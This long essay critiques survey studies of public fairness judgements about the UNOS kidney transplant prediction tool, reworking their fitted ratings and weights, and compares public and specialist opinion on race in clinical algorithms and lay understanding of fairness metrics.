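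The model turns this total into a rating by dividing the distance from zero into seven equal bands. A total within 1/7 of zero gets a 7, a total between 1/7 and 2/7 away gets a 6, and so on down to 1. Because people are inconsistent, the researchers add random variation and use a logit formula to give each of the seven ratings a probability. This is why they call it a discrete choice model, although participants never chose between two tools or two patients.

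A computer starts with random weights, predicts the ratings, compares them with the real ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. It looks for a single set of weights for the whole sample. For the 2024 tool, it found these:

| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Age | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (independence) | Share of patients with predicted acceptance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
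| Calibration | Share of predicted acceptances that were right | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy equality | Share of all predictions that were right | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of transplanted patients the tool identified | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | Share of other patients with predicted acceptance | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Overall misclassification | Share of transplanted patients the tool missed | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

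Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about equal accuracy and equal false alarm rates. The tool showed little difference between groups on either, so they infer that participants found it reasonably fair. The tool did much worse on equal opportunity, where the difference reached 0.46 for sex and −0.5 for age, but that rule had almost no weight.

The UNOS tool predicts months and probabilities, so the 2025 study compares whole distributions. It measures the gap between groups by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

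D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of each group with result x. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another have a long predicted wait. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.46 − 0.24 = 0.22. It would be zero if the groups were identical, and it has no upper limit.

The researchers calculate one divergence each for independence, separation and sufficiency, and treat the surgeon's decision whether to transplant as the actual outcome. The table gives each divergence, with the learned weight in brackets.

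| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Predicted public rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.09 (0.29) | 0.30 (0.31) | 0.01 (0.40) | 7, completely fair |
| Race | 0.13 (0.14) | 0.23 (0.44) | 0.02 (0.42) | 7, completely fair |
| Age | 4.10 (0.27) | 3.66 (0.39) | 1.08 (0.34) | 1, completely unfair |

The 2025 paper describes this as a strong preference for separation and sufficiency. With three rules, equal weights would be 0.33 each, so the preference is clear only for race. The 2025 result also fits poorly with the earlier one. Sufficiency had the highest weight for sex in 2025, but calibration, which is part of sufficiency, had a weight of 0.02 for sex in the 2024 study. The tools and the lists of rules were different, but if the same people answered both surveys in the same month, one would expect more agreement.

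The researchers consider the tool's difference between age groups clinically justified because age is one of the strongest predictors of death on the waiting list and of survival after a transplant. They advise UNOS to explain this to the public, since people who think the tool is unfair may stop trusting it.

A tool that ignored age would mislead surgeons about the risk of death, but the predicted waits also reflect American allocation policy, which directs the best kidneys towards patients with long life expectancy. In the example, the two patients under 50 wait six months and the patients over 70 wait between 19 and 33 months. Someone who gave the tool a 1 for age may have been objecting to that policy, and better public education about medical risk would not answer that objection.

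### Ratings that nobody reported

The 7s and the 1 are outputs of the fitted model. Neither paper reports people's answers, even as an average. Seventy-five people who each rated ten tables would have given 750 ratings for each comparison, and it would be surprising if they had agreed closely enough to average 7 or 1.

Another account of the project makes the high ratings harder to accept. Missouri S&T's *Bridging Algorithmic Fairness and Human Perception in AI for Transplant* describes a survey of 85 people on Prolific and reports that many felt the outcomes were unfair even when the model met technical standards of fairness. That summary concerns a method in which people agree or disagree with the tool's decisions, so both results could be true, and the averages would help to settle whether they are.

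The weights also rest on less information than the 750 ratings suggest. The model predicts the same rating for everyone who sees a given table, so people's answers affect the weights only through each table's average. For each comparison, the 2024 study estimates six weights from ten averages. More participants would make those averages more precise but would not increase their number. In the researchers' simulations, extra participants improved the fit very little.

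Those simulations offer some support for the method. When every simulated person cared only about independence, the 2025 procedure gave that rule a weight of about 0.95. But when the simulated people were split evenly between the three rules, the rule with the highest weight changed between runs. The 2024 procedure also failed to settle properly when it started from equal weights. Neither paper gives a margin of error for the survey's weights or shows that repeated runs produce the same weights.

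The simulated people also followed the model by design, so their answers can show that the computer recovers weights when people think this way, but not whether real people do. The computer would still assign a set of weights to someone who gave every table a 6 because they trust surgeons.

### How unfairness cancels out in the 2024 model

In the 2024 list, equal opportunity compares the share of transplanted patients that the tool identified, and overall misclassification compares the share that it missed, so the two shares always add up to 100%. If the share identified is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, the share missed is 20 points lower, and the two differences are +0.20 and −0.20. If a person cared only about missed patients and split their weight equally between the two rules, their total would be zero and the model would predict a rating of 7, however badly the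 tool treated one sex.

The same thing happens with the rules that received the most weight. Consider 100 men and 100 women, of whom ten in each group received a kidney. Suppose the tool is right about every woman but predicts acceptance for every man. With the learned weights for sex, the calculation is as follows:

| Rule | Men | Women | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
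| Statistical parity | 100% | 10% | +0.90 | 0.19 | +0.171 |
| Calibration | 10% | 100% | −0.90 | 0.02 | −0.018 |
| Accuracy equality | 10% | 100% | −0.90 | 0.48 | −0.432 |
| Equal opportunity | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | 100% | 0% | +1.00 | 0.24 | +0.240 |
| Overall misclassification | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **−0.039** |

The total is well within 1/7 of zero, so the predicted rating is 7 if the random variation is small. By this calculation, the public would find the tool completely fair even though it is perfect for women and useless for men. With the weights for race and age, the same pattern gives totals of 0.01 and 0.10, which also correspond to a rating of 7.

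This happens because the model keeps the plus and minus signs when it adds the differences together. False alarms reduce accuracy, so a group with more false alarms has a positive difference on the false-alarm rule and a negative difference on the accuracy rule. Eight or nine of every ten patients in the survey's tables did not get the kidney, so accuracy depends almost entirely on false alarms. A person who cared about both rules would presumably dislike such a tool twice as much, but in the model the two differences offset each other.

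This also casts doubt on the weights. If participants gave high ratings for any reason, the computer could match them by finding weights that make the differences cancel. The apparent preference for equal accuracy and equal false alarm rates may partly result from this. Using the absolute value of each difference would fix the problem, and one of the two complementary rules could be dropped.

### Recalculating the 2025 ratings

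The 2025 model avoids negative numbers, because a divergence cannot fall below zero. Its difficulty is that divergences have no upper limit, whereas the model needs a total between 0 and 1. The paper therefore has each person rescale the three divergences within a table:

scaled value = (largest − this one) / (largest − smallest).

For sex, the largest divergence is 0.30 and the smallest is 0.01. Independence, at 0.09, becomes (0.30 − 0.09)/(0.30 − 0.01) = 0.72. Separation becomes 0 and sufficiency becomes 1. With the learned weights, the total is

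0.29 × 0.72 + 0.31 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.61.

The paper divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal bands, with 7 at the bottom and 1 at the top. A total of 0.61 lies between 4/7 and 5/7, which corresponds to a rating of 3. The published rating is 7. The same steps for race and age give these results:

| | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled independence | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Scaled separation | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
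| Scaled sufficiency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Rating from the printed equations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted total without scaling | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.90 |
| Rating without scaling | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Published rating | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Age comes out as the fairest of the three comparisons under the printed equations, though its divergences are by far the largest. This is partly because the scaling removes the size of the divergences, so multiplying every divergence for sex by a hundred would not change the scaled values. The scale also runs backwards, since the rule that the tool satisfies best gets a 1, but a total near 1 means unfair. Reversing the scale would give ratings of 5 for sex, 4 for race and 3 for age, a more sensible order but still far from the published ratings.

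The recalculation reproduces all three published ratings if it leaves out the scaling and counts any total above 1 as a 1 on the rating scale. The researchers' code may well have left out the scaling too, since their printed formula for adjusting the weights also uses the unscaled divergences. The recalculation cannot settle whether it did, because it uses divergences pooled over all ten tables, whereas the model works table by table, and because the paper does not report the settings for random variation.

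If the code skipped the scaling, the ratings depended very little on what participants thought. The smallest divergence for age is 1.08, so the total would exceed 1 and the rating would be 1 whatever weights participants gave the rules. No set of weights could produce a rating below 5 for sex or below 6 for race. Weighting all three rules equally, without surveying anyone, would also give ratings of 7 for sex, 7 for race and 1 for age. The published ratings would then amount to an expert measurement of the gaps between groups on a scale from 1 to 7.

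The equations above come from the May 2025 version. Missouri S&T's *Outputs*, the project's publication list, includes the 2024 conference paper and Telukunta's 2025 doctoral dissertation, but no journal or conference version of the 2025 paper.

### Surgeons' decisions as the outcome

To test separation or sufficiency, the researchers needed to know what happened to patients. A transplant recipient's outcome takes two to five years to learn, so they used the surgeon's decision as a proxy. Telukunta and colleagues criticise other work for using the same proxy, since surgeons may be biased, and state that their own study addresses only the neglect of public opinion.

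The bias is a real possibility. If surgeons too often refused kidneys on behalf of Black patients, a tool that accurately predicted those refusals would do well on accuracy equality because it had learned the surgeons' habits. The American algorithm that predicted health costs also looked fair when judged by those costs.

A record of "no transplant" is also ambiguous. The surgeon may have declined the kidney, or a patient higher on the list may have taken it first. Each table has ten patients and at most two kidneys, so at least eight patients could not get one, however suitable they were.

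The UNOS tool predicts a patient's risk of death, not the surgeon's decision. A natural test of sufficiency would check whether patients with a predicted 20% risk of death died equally often in every group. The 2025 study instead tests whether surgeons transplanted them equally often. A tool could pass the study's test while seriously underestimating the risk for one group.

The 2025 paper argues that the low weight on independence for race shows that participants clearly understood that surgeons see the tool's predictions before they decide. But the records date from 2021 and 2022, before UNOS introduced the tool nationally in 2023. Apart from some at the pilot centres, the surgeons in these tables could not have seen the predictions, which the researchers added afterwards.

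### Ten tables and 290 transplants

Even a participant with perfect attention could not have detected most kinds of unfairness from ten tables. Suppose the 2024 tool misses 20% of the transplanted patients in one group and 30% in another, a gap that would worry most auditors. The standard formula gives the number of transplanted patients needed in each group to detect it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

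The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap when there is one. Meeting both standards takes about 580 transplanted patients across the two groups. The survey's ten tables had between 10 and 20 patients.

At one or two transplants per table, a participant would have to study 290 to 580 tables. Participants spent about two minutes on each table, so this would take 10 to 19 hours, and they would have to keep a tally. Comparing Black patients with everyone else would take longer, because only a quarter of the patients were Black. Recruiting more participants would not help, since they would all be looking at the same few transplants.

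Small numbers make the fairness scores unreliable too. If 15 transplants went to nine men and six women, and the tool really identified 70% of each group, chance alone could easily produce a 40-point gap in either direction. The 46-point gap between men and women that Telukunta and colleagues report may therefore mean little, if it comes from the survey's own tables. Testing the UNOS tool for separation by race requires estimating the spread of its predictions for Black patients who received a transplant, and the survey probably included three to five of them.

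Some of the rules cannot be applied within a single table. In the printed example, the only patient who receives the kidney is a woman, so the share of transplanted men whom the tool identified is zero out of zero. The model requires a score for every rule in every table, but neither paper explains how the researchers handled these cases.

### What the design still offers

Showing people a real tool's predictions has advantages over describing an imaginary algorithm. Participants can react to features that researchers did not think to ask about, such as a patient who lives 220 miles from the hospital. Separate questions on age, sex and race can also show where people's objections lie. The most useful result for this purpose would be a simple average rating for each question, with separate averages for older and Black participants, because it would be evidence of perceived fairness that doesn't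 depend on assumptions about hidden rules.

Researchers could also test whether the ratings respond to unfairness by showing half the participants the tool's real predictions and the other half an altered version that makes more mistakes about Black patients. If both halves gave similar ratings on race, the ratings could not be used to detect unequal treatment. If the altered version got lower ratings, researchers could change one kind of error at a time and see which kind people minded most. The present surveys cannot separate the rules because the researchers did not control how the tool's errors differed from table to table.

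Participants also do not need to find the errors themselves. The team prepared 624 tables for the 2025 simulations, with at least 624 transplants among them. An auditor could calculate the error rates from all of these tables and show participants the results. Participants would then rate how much the differences matter, a question lay people can answer.

Telukunta and Nadendla had earlier proposed asking patients only whether they agree with each of a tool's decisions, which is less demanding than asking for a rating. They point out that a patient or donor cannot judge from a kidney's quality score whether a surgeon should accept it, and so cannot supply the "right" answer against which to measure a tool. A disagreement shows what the person would have preferred if the tool has only two possible outputs, but if it gives scores from 1 to 10, someone who disagrees with an 8 might have preferred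 any of the other nine scores.

Some fairness rules need only the rate of disagreement. If people reject 10% of the tool's high scores for men and 25% of those for women, the gap in calibration, as lay people see it, is 15 percentage points. Equal opportunity also depends on how many good matches people think the tool missed, which the rate of disagreement doesn't show. Suppose a tool gives 40% of a group the label "good match", one of several labels, and people agree with three-quarters of these, or 30% of the group. The tool has found 33% of the good matches (30 of 90 in every 100 patients) if people think all of the other 60% are good matches too, and 100% if they think none of them are.

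Telukunta and Nadendla take the midpoint between such limits as their estimate. When two groups have the same limits, the estimated gap is zero, although the true gap could be as large as 67 points. Asking people what they would have preferred whenever they disagree would remove most of this uncertainty but make the survey longer. Telukunta and Nadendla tested the method on simulated disagreements based on 400 online workers' judgements about COMPAS, so its value for kidney patients is still unknown.

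The choice of method matters because the team plans to act on the answers. *Fair Kidney Placement*, a page about the wider project, says one aim is to adjust a model's output to satisfy the fairness rule indicated by respondents' combined preferences. If that rule were independence, applying it to age in the UNOS tool would require the same predicted risk of death for patients of 24 and 78. Before such a change, it would be worth asking people who gave low ratings for age whether they wanted different predictions or a different way of allocating kidneys.

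## Public and professional answers compared

People can say which facts a tool should use without seeing its errors, so researchers can survey them about this more easily than about how fair the tool is. Many of the questions have been about race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Medical students led the early campaign that persuaded medical societies to remove race from some equations, and the campaign gained support after the murder of George Floyd. In polls, however, most of the public accepts race as an input.

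### Two polls on race

Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, surveyed 1,750 American adults in September 2024 through the polling company YouGov. They recruited extra Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents to report each group separately, and weighted the answers to correct for this. Given the choice, 79.8% preferred their physician to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% preferred their physician to leave race out.

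The wording favours the first option, because few people want their doctor to ignore information. Another item asked whether people agreed that "there are no circumstances under which a doctor should use my race". 22.0% agreed, 49.7% disagreed, and about 28% did neither. About one in five people opposed the use of race on each item, but only half firmly supported it on the second. People without a firm view probably picked "all available information" when they had to choose.

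Opposition also depended on the example. Only 8.8% of respondents were uncomfortable with using race in a hypothetical algorithm that predicts cancer risk. So at least 13% agreed that doctors should never use their race but reported no discomfort with the cancer tool. They may have felt neutral about the tool or misread the "no circumstances" statement.

Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to prefer leaving race out (28.8% and 30.4%) than White and Asian respondents (17.1% and 17.2%). The gap between Black and White respondents is about 12 percentage points. Given the published margins of error, it could be anywhere from roughly 6 to 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even so, about seven in ten Black and Hispanic respondents wanted their doctor to use everything, including race.

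*Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 994 adults in 43 countries. The researchers recruited volunteers on Prolific and set quotas to make ten racial and ethnic categories roughly equal in size. Half the respondents were 32 or younger. The percentages therefore apply to this sample and are not estimates of opinion in any one country. James Diao and Emma Pierson worked on both polls, so the two are not fully independent.

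In the international poll, 75.3% of respondents were comfortable with a cancer risk calculator using race or ethnicity, and 47.1% were comfortable with it using a postal code. The percentage who were uncomfortable can be calculated from the published "net comfort" scores, which are the percentage comfortable minus the percentage uncomfortable.

| | Diao and colleagues | Adibi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
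| Respondents | 1,750 in the United States | 994 in 43 countries |
| Uncomfortable with race in a cancer calculator | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| Uncomfortable with postal or ZIP code | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| Agree that doctors should never use race | 22.0% | 12.8% |

The international respondents were more likely to be uncomfortable with race in the calculator but less likely to want to rule it out altogether. Neither item precisely measures how many people oppose the practice.

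Some people accept race as an input but dislike the categories. Depending on the calculator, between 22.1% and 42.9% of the international respondents disagreed that its racial categories represented them well. The old lung equations, for example, had four groups and used an average of them for everyone else. A choice between keeping race and removing it does not capture this complaint.

People's comfort with including race in a clinical tool also doesn't show which fairness rule they want. Including race usually serves sufficiency in a cancer calculator but independence in spirometry, so someone who approves of it in both cases has supported two different rules, probably without knowing it.

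### Permission, postcodes and income

Americans objected more to doctors using race without asking than to the use of race itself. In the poll by Diao and colleagues, 31.3% were uncomfortable if their physician used race without asking, compared with 8.3% if the physician discussed how and why it mattered. Among the international respondents, 87.9% were comfortable if a clinician explained the reason.

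Only 8.6% of the American respondents said anyone had ever told them that their race had played a part in a medical decision or recommendation. The most favourable answers therefore concern a conversation that most respondents do not remember having. A hospital could not fairly cite those answers to defend a formula that it applies by computer without telling anyone.

Some people who want to remove race would replace it with measures of social circumstances, such as the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. The polls suggest that patients may like these measures less than race. Of the Americans asked about the cancer algorithm, 22.3% objected to ZIP codes and 39.3% to income, which is more than four times the share who objected to race. They may see income as private, or may not see what it has to do with cancer. The percentages don't show which, and the difference matters because an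 explanation might answer the second objection but not the first.

### Lung specialists and the public

The international poll also asked people to choose between versions of real calculators with and without race. For kidney function, heart risk and spirometry, 40.0% to 47.6% of respondents preferred the version with race, and 16.7% to 28.2% preferred the version without it. Respondents came closest to the medical societies' position on spirometry, where 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones.

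In spring 2024, Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues asked American lung specialists for their general recommendation on the race-specific equations (*Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, 2026). They emailed 231 doctors through two lung charities and received 66 replies.

| Spirometry | Public | Lung specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 994 | 66 |
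| Preferred race-specific equations | 40.0% | 9% |
| Preferred equations without race | 28.2% | 64% |
| Gave another answer or none | 31.8% | 27% |

Among people who chose one of the two main options, 59% of the public and about 13% of the specialists chose the race-specific equations. The 64% figure is based on 66 replies and has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

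A bigger problem is that almost all the respondents (95%) worked in academic medicine, where Brems and colleagues think doctors are more likely to know and follow the new recommendation. The 42 who favoured race-neutral equations were 18% of the doctors who received the questionnaire, and the views of the 165 who did not answer are unknown. Meredith McCormack, who worked on the survey, also co-wrote the American Thoracic Society recommendation it covered.

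Professional opinion had also changed recently. Brems and colleagues cite a 2021 survey, conducted before the society's recommendation, in which most clinicians favoured race-specific equations. That survey covered trainees and their programme directors, so the two samples differ, but a comparison made in 2021 might have found that the public and the profession roughly agreed.

In the 2024 survey, the only characteristic significantly related to a doctor's opinion was whether their laboratory had already switched to race-neutral equations. Doctors whose laboratory had switched had 5.4 times the odds of favouring these equations. If half of the other doctors favoured them, about 84% of doctors in laboratories that had switched would. Doctors may have come to like what they were already using, or they may have persuaded their laboratories to adopt what they liked. More than half of the respondents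 interpreted tests for a laboratory, and eight directed one.

### Patients on the kidney task force

Patients took part in the decision about kidney equations. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes a task force that the American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation set up in 2020, with patients among its members. Over ten months, the task force compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function, with and without race. Its criteria included accuracy against measured kidney function, the consequences for care, and patient-centredness. It also heard testimony from patients and community members.

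How much influence this testimony could have is less clear. In March 2021, three months before the task force finished, the American Society of Nephrology wrote to its members that equations for kidney function should not include race. After that, patients were more likely to influence which equation replaced the old one than whether race stayed.

Task force members and poll respondents also had different tasks. The members compared particular equations and their consequences over several months, whereas the median American respondent finished the whole questionnaire in under 12 minutes. If the patients on the task force agreed with the doctors and the poll respondents did not, this could be because the patients learned more, because they had kidney disease, or because the organisers chose people who were already inclined to agree.

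### Interviews and written submissions

Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite the polls and two qualitative studies as signs that the public largely accepts the use of race when doctors are open about it and have a clinical reason. Neither qualitative study supports this claim well.

Schmidt, Shohet and colleagues (2023), in *Patients' Perspectives on Race and the Use of Race-Based Algorithms*, interviewed 23 patients at a Boston safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay. Fifteen identified as Black or African American. Most of the patients interviewed did not know that clinical equations had used race, and most rejected its use.

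The sample is small, but chance alone probably does not explain the contrast with the polls. If 30% of such patients opposed using race, as among Hispanic respondents in the American poll, a random group of 23 would contain a majority of opponents only about one time in fifty. The patients were not a random group, however. Many described deep mistrust of the health system, and non-White patients recounted experiences ranging from small slights to open racism.

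The interviews also covered equations that doctors actually use. In Boston University's press release about the study, *Most Patients Unaware of How Race is Used to Make Risk Assessments*, Insa Schmidt says, for example, that using race to calculate lung function can make Black patients less likely to receive disability support. Learning this gives a patient a specific reason to object, which a question about "all available information" doesn't provide.

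The other study, *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 42 written replies to an American federal agency's request for information and did not sample the public. Only five replies came from individuals. The rest came from organisations, including 16 professional bodies and nine health technology organisations.

These replies are better evidence of disagreement among professionals. Some argued for removing race from algorithms. One professional body warned that removing it from the kidney equation underestimated African American patients' kidney function and could lead to premature dialysis or transplants. Another feared that surgeons would avoid minority patients if risk models left out race, because the surgeons' results would look worse than expected. The replies were also divided over using social measures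 such as income and housing, which can reduce poorer people's access to care just as using race can reduce minority patients'.

Many of these bodies agreed that patients knew little about this. One academic respondent had interviewed women about a calculator, and most learned only during the interview that it used race or ethnicity.

### Fair inputs for extra hospital care

The race polls mostly concern estimates that patients want to be accurate. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, a master's thesis supervised by James Wright, Albach (2021) instead asked online workers about a program that helps doctors decide who gets scarce additional care by predicting which patients will need to return to hospital. The workers rated how fair it was to use each of eight facts: age, gender, race, place of residence, the treating hospital, the current admission,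 the number of emergency discharges and any history of major illness. Other workers rated inputs for bail, child protection, insurance, loans or unemployment aid.

The workers disagreed about most of the inputs. To measure agreement, Albach sorted the answers into unfair, neutral and fair, and calculated

consensus = 1 − H / log₂3, where H = −Σ p log₂p

and p is the share of answers in each category. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the answers split evenly three ways. Across the six settings, only 10 of the 56 inputs scored above 0.5, and 30 scored below 0.3. This is a demanding measure, since an input that 80% call fair, 10% neutral and 10% unfair scores only 0.42. A low score can therefore hide a large majority.

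The workers also said whether each input was relevant, reliable, private, a cause of the outcome, or likely to harm protected groups, among other things. A statistical model used these answers to predict whether a person would call the input fair, and was right 79% of the time in the hospital setting. Answers about relevance alone predicted these fairness judgements better than all the other answers combined.

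Since "relevant" might just be another word for "fair", Albach ran the survey again with new workers and asked instead whether the fact would make decisions more accurate. In most settings, these answers also predicted fairness ratings better than everything else combined. People who think a fact improves decisions tend to think it is fair to use, which fits the high support for using race in a cancer calculator.

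The hospital result changed when Albach left out white respondents. In the survey that asked about accuracy, the best predictor became whether the fact could cause the patient's return to hospital. On that view, it might be unfair to use a postcode that helps the prediction but does not itself make anyone ill. But the finding is fragile because it rests on roughly 30 people. That survey had 585 workers across six settings, or just under 100 in each, and about two-thirds of Albach's workers were white.

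### Wording and knowledge

The specialists and the public answered different questions about spirometry, which may explain some of the 31-point gap in their support for race-specific equations. Wording can have large effects. In the American poll, the share of uncomfortable respondents changed by 23 points depending on whether the physician discussed race or used it without asking. Researchers could test whether wording contributes to the gap by giving both groups both questions in random order.

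Albach tested one change of wording in a pilot with 50 workers. Some read that a machine learning program was involved in the decision, and others read about a human decision. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but a sample this small could detect only a large effect.

Specialists may also know things that would change the public's mind. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* and the survey of lung specialists both refer to studies of what happened when equations left out race, which few poll respondents will have read. But Brems and colleagues found gaps in their specialists' own knowledge. They asked how the results of a Black patient and a White patient of the same age, sex and height would compare under each type of equation. Of the 63 who answered, 60% were right about the race-specific equations and 81% about the race-neutral ones, but only 51% about both.

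The doctors who got at least one answer right were not significantly more likely to favour race-neutral equations. This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because 57 of the 63 did so, leaving only six for comparison.

An experiment can test the effect of knowledge by changing what people are told. Albach describes one by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who asked online workers whether it was fair to use each of nine facts to predict reoffending. They then asked again, supposing that the fact made predictions more accurate, and again, supposing that it made Black people more likely to be labelled high risk. For every fact, slightly more people called its use fair under the first supposition, and notably fewer did under the second. Support for using race in a clinical tool would probably also fall if people learned that it disadvantaged Black patients.

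Survey designers have to decide which facts to tell respondents, and specialists dispute some of these facts. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a study of Black patients with kidney disease, found that estimates without race were closer to measured kidney function, while an earlier study had found the opposite. Telling respondents about only one of these results would push them towards one answer.

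### Values and personal stakes

The specialists' reasons suggest that differences in values only partly explain why their answers differ from the public's. Asked for the greatest advantage of race-neutral equations, 48% of the specialists mentioned equity, fairness or bias, but 40% mentioned more accurate results. The workers in Albach's study also cared about accuracy. A specialist who thinks including race makes an equation less accurate and a member of the public who thinks it makes the equation more accurate could both be favoring the version they believe is more accurate.

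Albach's questionnaire asks each person both how a fact affects accuracy and whether it is fair to use. If specialists also completed it, their answers could show whether they disagree with lay people about fairness because of different values or different beliefs about accuracy. If specialists and lay people who agreed about accuracy still disagreed about fairness, the difference would more likely lie in their values. Some doubt would remain, because people may persuade themselves that a fact they consider fair is also useful.

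Personal stakes could matter as well, but the racial makeup of the two groups does not explain the gap on spirometry. Only one of the 66 specialists was Black, and 61 were White or Asian. In the American poll, White and Asian respondents were the least likely to want race left out, so if the specialists had answered like other people of their race, they would have favoured race-specific equations more than the general public did.

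Adibi and colleagues found similar answers across racial groups and among people who had experienced racism in health care. This contradicts the 12-point difference between Black and White Americans less than it seems to, because with ten categories of about 99 people each, a comparison of two categories would detect a difference of that size only about half the time.

Race is also a poor measure of what someone stands to lose. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* found that leaving the race adjustment out of the kidney function equation shortened the median time to transplant eligibility by 1.9 years for Black patients with kidney disease. The American transplant network later decided to backdate the waiting times of Black patients affected by the old equation, as the National Kidney Foundation (NKF) and ASN reported. These patients had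 a much more direct interest in the equation than a typical poll respondent.

People of the same race can have opposite interests in how lung function is assessed. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the new equations increased the number of Black patients classified as having restricted lung function by nearly 40%. This could help a patient who needs treatment but harm a healthy job applicant. Researchers could survey both about the same equation, telling each how it would affect them, to see how far their answers follow their interests.

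## Whether lay fairness judgements are informed and stable

The public can seem to disagree with specialists about fairness only because people misread the question or would have answered differently a week later. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly with questions about jobs, loans and courts. The main medical evidence comes from people who repeatedly chose between the same kidney patients.

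### Understanding the rules

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people understood a fairness rule after reading a plain explanation of it. In their first survey, 147 people read about a rule called independence, which in the hiring version required women's share of the job offers to equal their share of the applicants. Participants then answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets a manager hire only the most qualified people. They got 6.2 right on average. Guessing would have given about four right answers, because seven of the questions had only two options.

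The second survey gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules: independence, equal miss rates, equal false alarm rates, or both (separation). The average comprehension score was 53%, not far above chance. Those who could explain the rule correctly in their own words averaged 83%.

The rule of equal miss rates was the hardest to understand. People who read about it scored 11 percentage points lower than people who read about independence, after allowing for education. But answers about equal miss rates were so inconsistent that Saha and colleagues scored only four of the nine questions, compared with seven for independence, so the two scores come from different tests. The hiring setting may also have made the rule harder, since several participants wondered why an employer would turn down qualified people. Patients know that a test can miss a disease, so they might find the rule easier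 to follow in medicine.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the second survey, the typical participant agreed that they were confident about applying the rule, but confidence was unrelated to score. Kecki and Said's respondents could choose "I do not understand the options", but that would identify only those who knew they were confused. Sasaki and colleagues instead used comprehension questions and dropped people who got more than half of them wrong. But dropping low scorers leaves a more educated sample, because in Saha and colleagues' survey, people with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

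Understanding was also somewhat related to approval. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 for understanding, and people who agreed with it averaged 5.5. Saha and colleagues worry that those who understand an unfair system least will also protest least. The second survey gives this worry little support, because the correlation between liking a rule and understanding it was −0.11, which means differences in understanding accounted for only about 1% of the variation in approval.

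A more serious problem for experiments on fairness rules is that many people did not keep to the rule they were given. In the first survey, 57 of the 146 people who answered the question said they had relied wholly or partly on their own ideas of fairness. They scored lower than the rest and were less able to explain the rule, which suggests they fell back on their own ideas because they had not understood it. If people do the same when they choose between rules, those who vote for independence may only be expressing what they already thought was fair.

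### Scatterplots and human analysts

People who understand a question may still answer differently depending on how it is presented. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* describes an online experiment in which 80 people rated the fairness of individual predictors, shown as text or as a scatterplot, with or without the actual outcomes. Ratings of the same predictors differed significantly between text and scatterplot. They also varied with the scenario and with the participant's gender and education.

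A survey designer therefore influences the answer by choosing a format. In the kidney surveys, participants had to find patterns in tables of ten patients. A scatterplot of predicted waits against age would have made the difference between young and old patients obvious, and might have lowered the ratings for age without any change to the tool.

Ratings also depend on who people think made the prediction. In another online experiment, researchers attributed identical predictions about loan repayment either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. Participants considered the model's predictions less fair and harder to interpret. The difference tended to grow when the predictions contained errors biased against one group, so participants judged the same bias more harshly when they thought it came from the model.

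The medical evidence on this point is mixed. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) reviews a study by Formosa and colleagues in which 478 North Americans imagined themselves as patients facing decisions about diagnosis or scarce treatments such as organ transplants. Participants generally thought a human was the more appropriate decision-maker. The paper also covers a survey of 958 Dutch adults who, on the whole, expected AI to be fairer than people. The Dutch respondents compared AI and humans in general rather than in a specific case.

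Fairness ratings also depend on whether a tool makes the decision or advises the person who does. Most clinical prediction tools only advise a doctor. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, showed about 3,900 Germans short descriptions of decisions about bank products, jobs, release from prison and help for the unemployed. People rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions made mainly by a human. They rated decisions made by a human with an algorithm's recommendation about as fair as the mainly human ones. A survey that describes a kidney tool as choosing the patient would probably get lower ratings than one that describes it as informing the surgeon.

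### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

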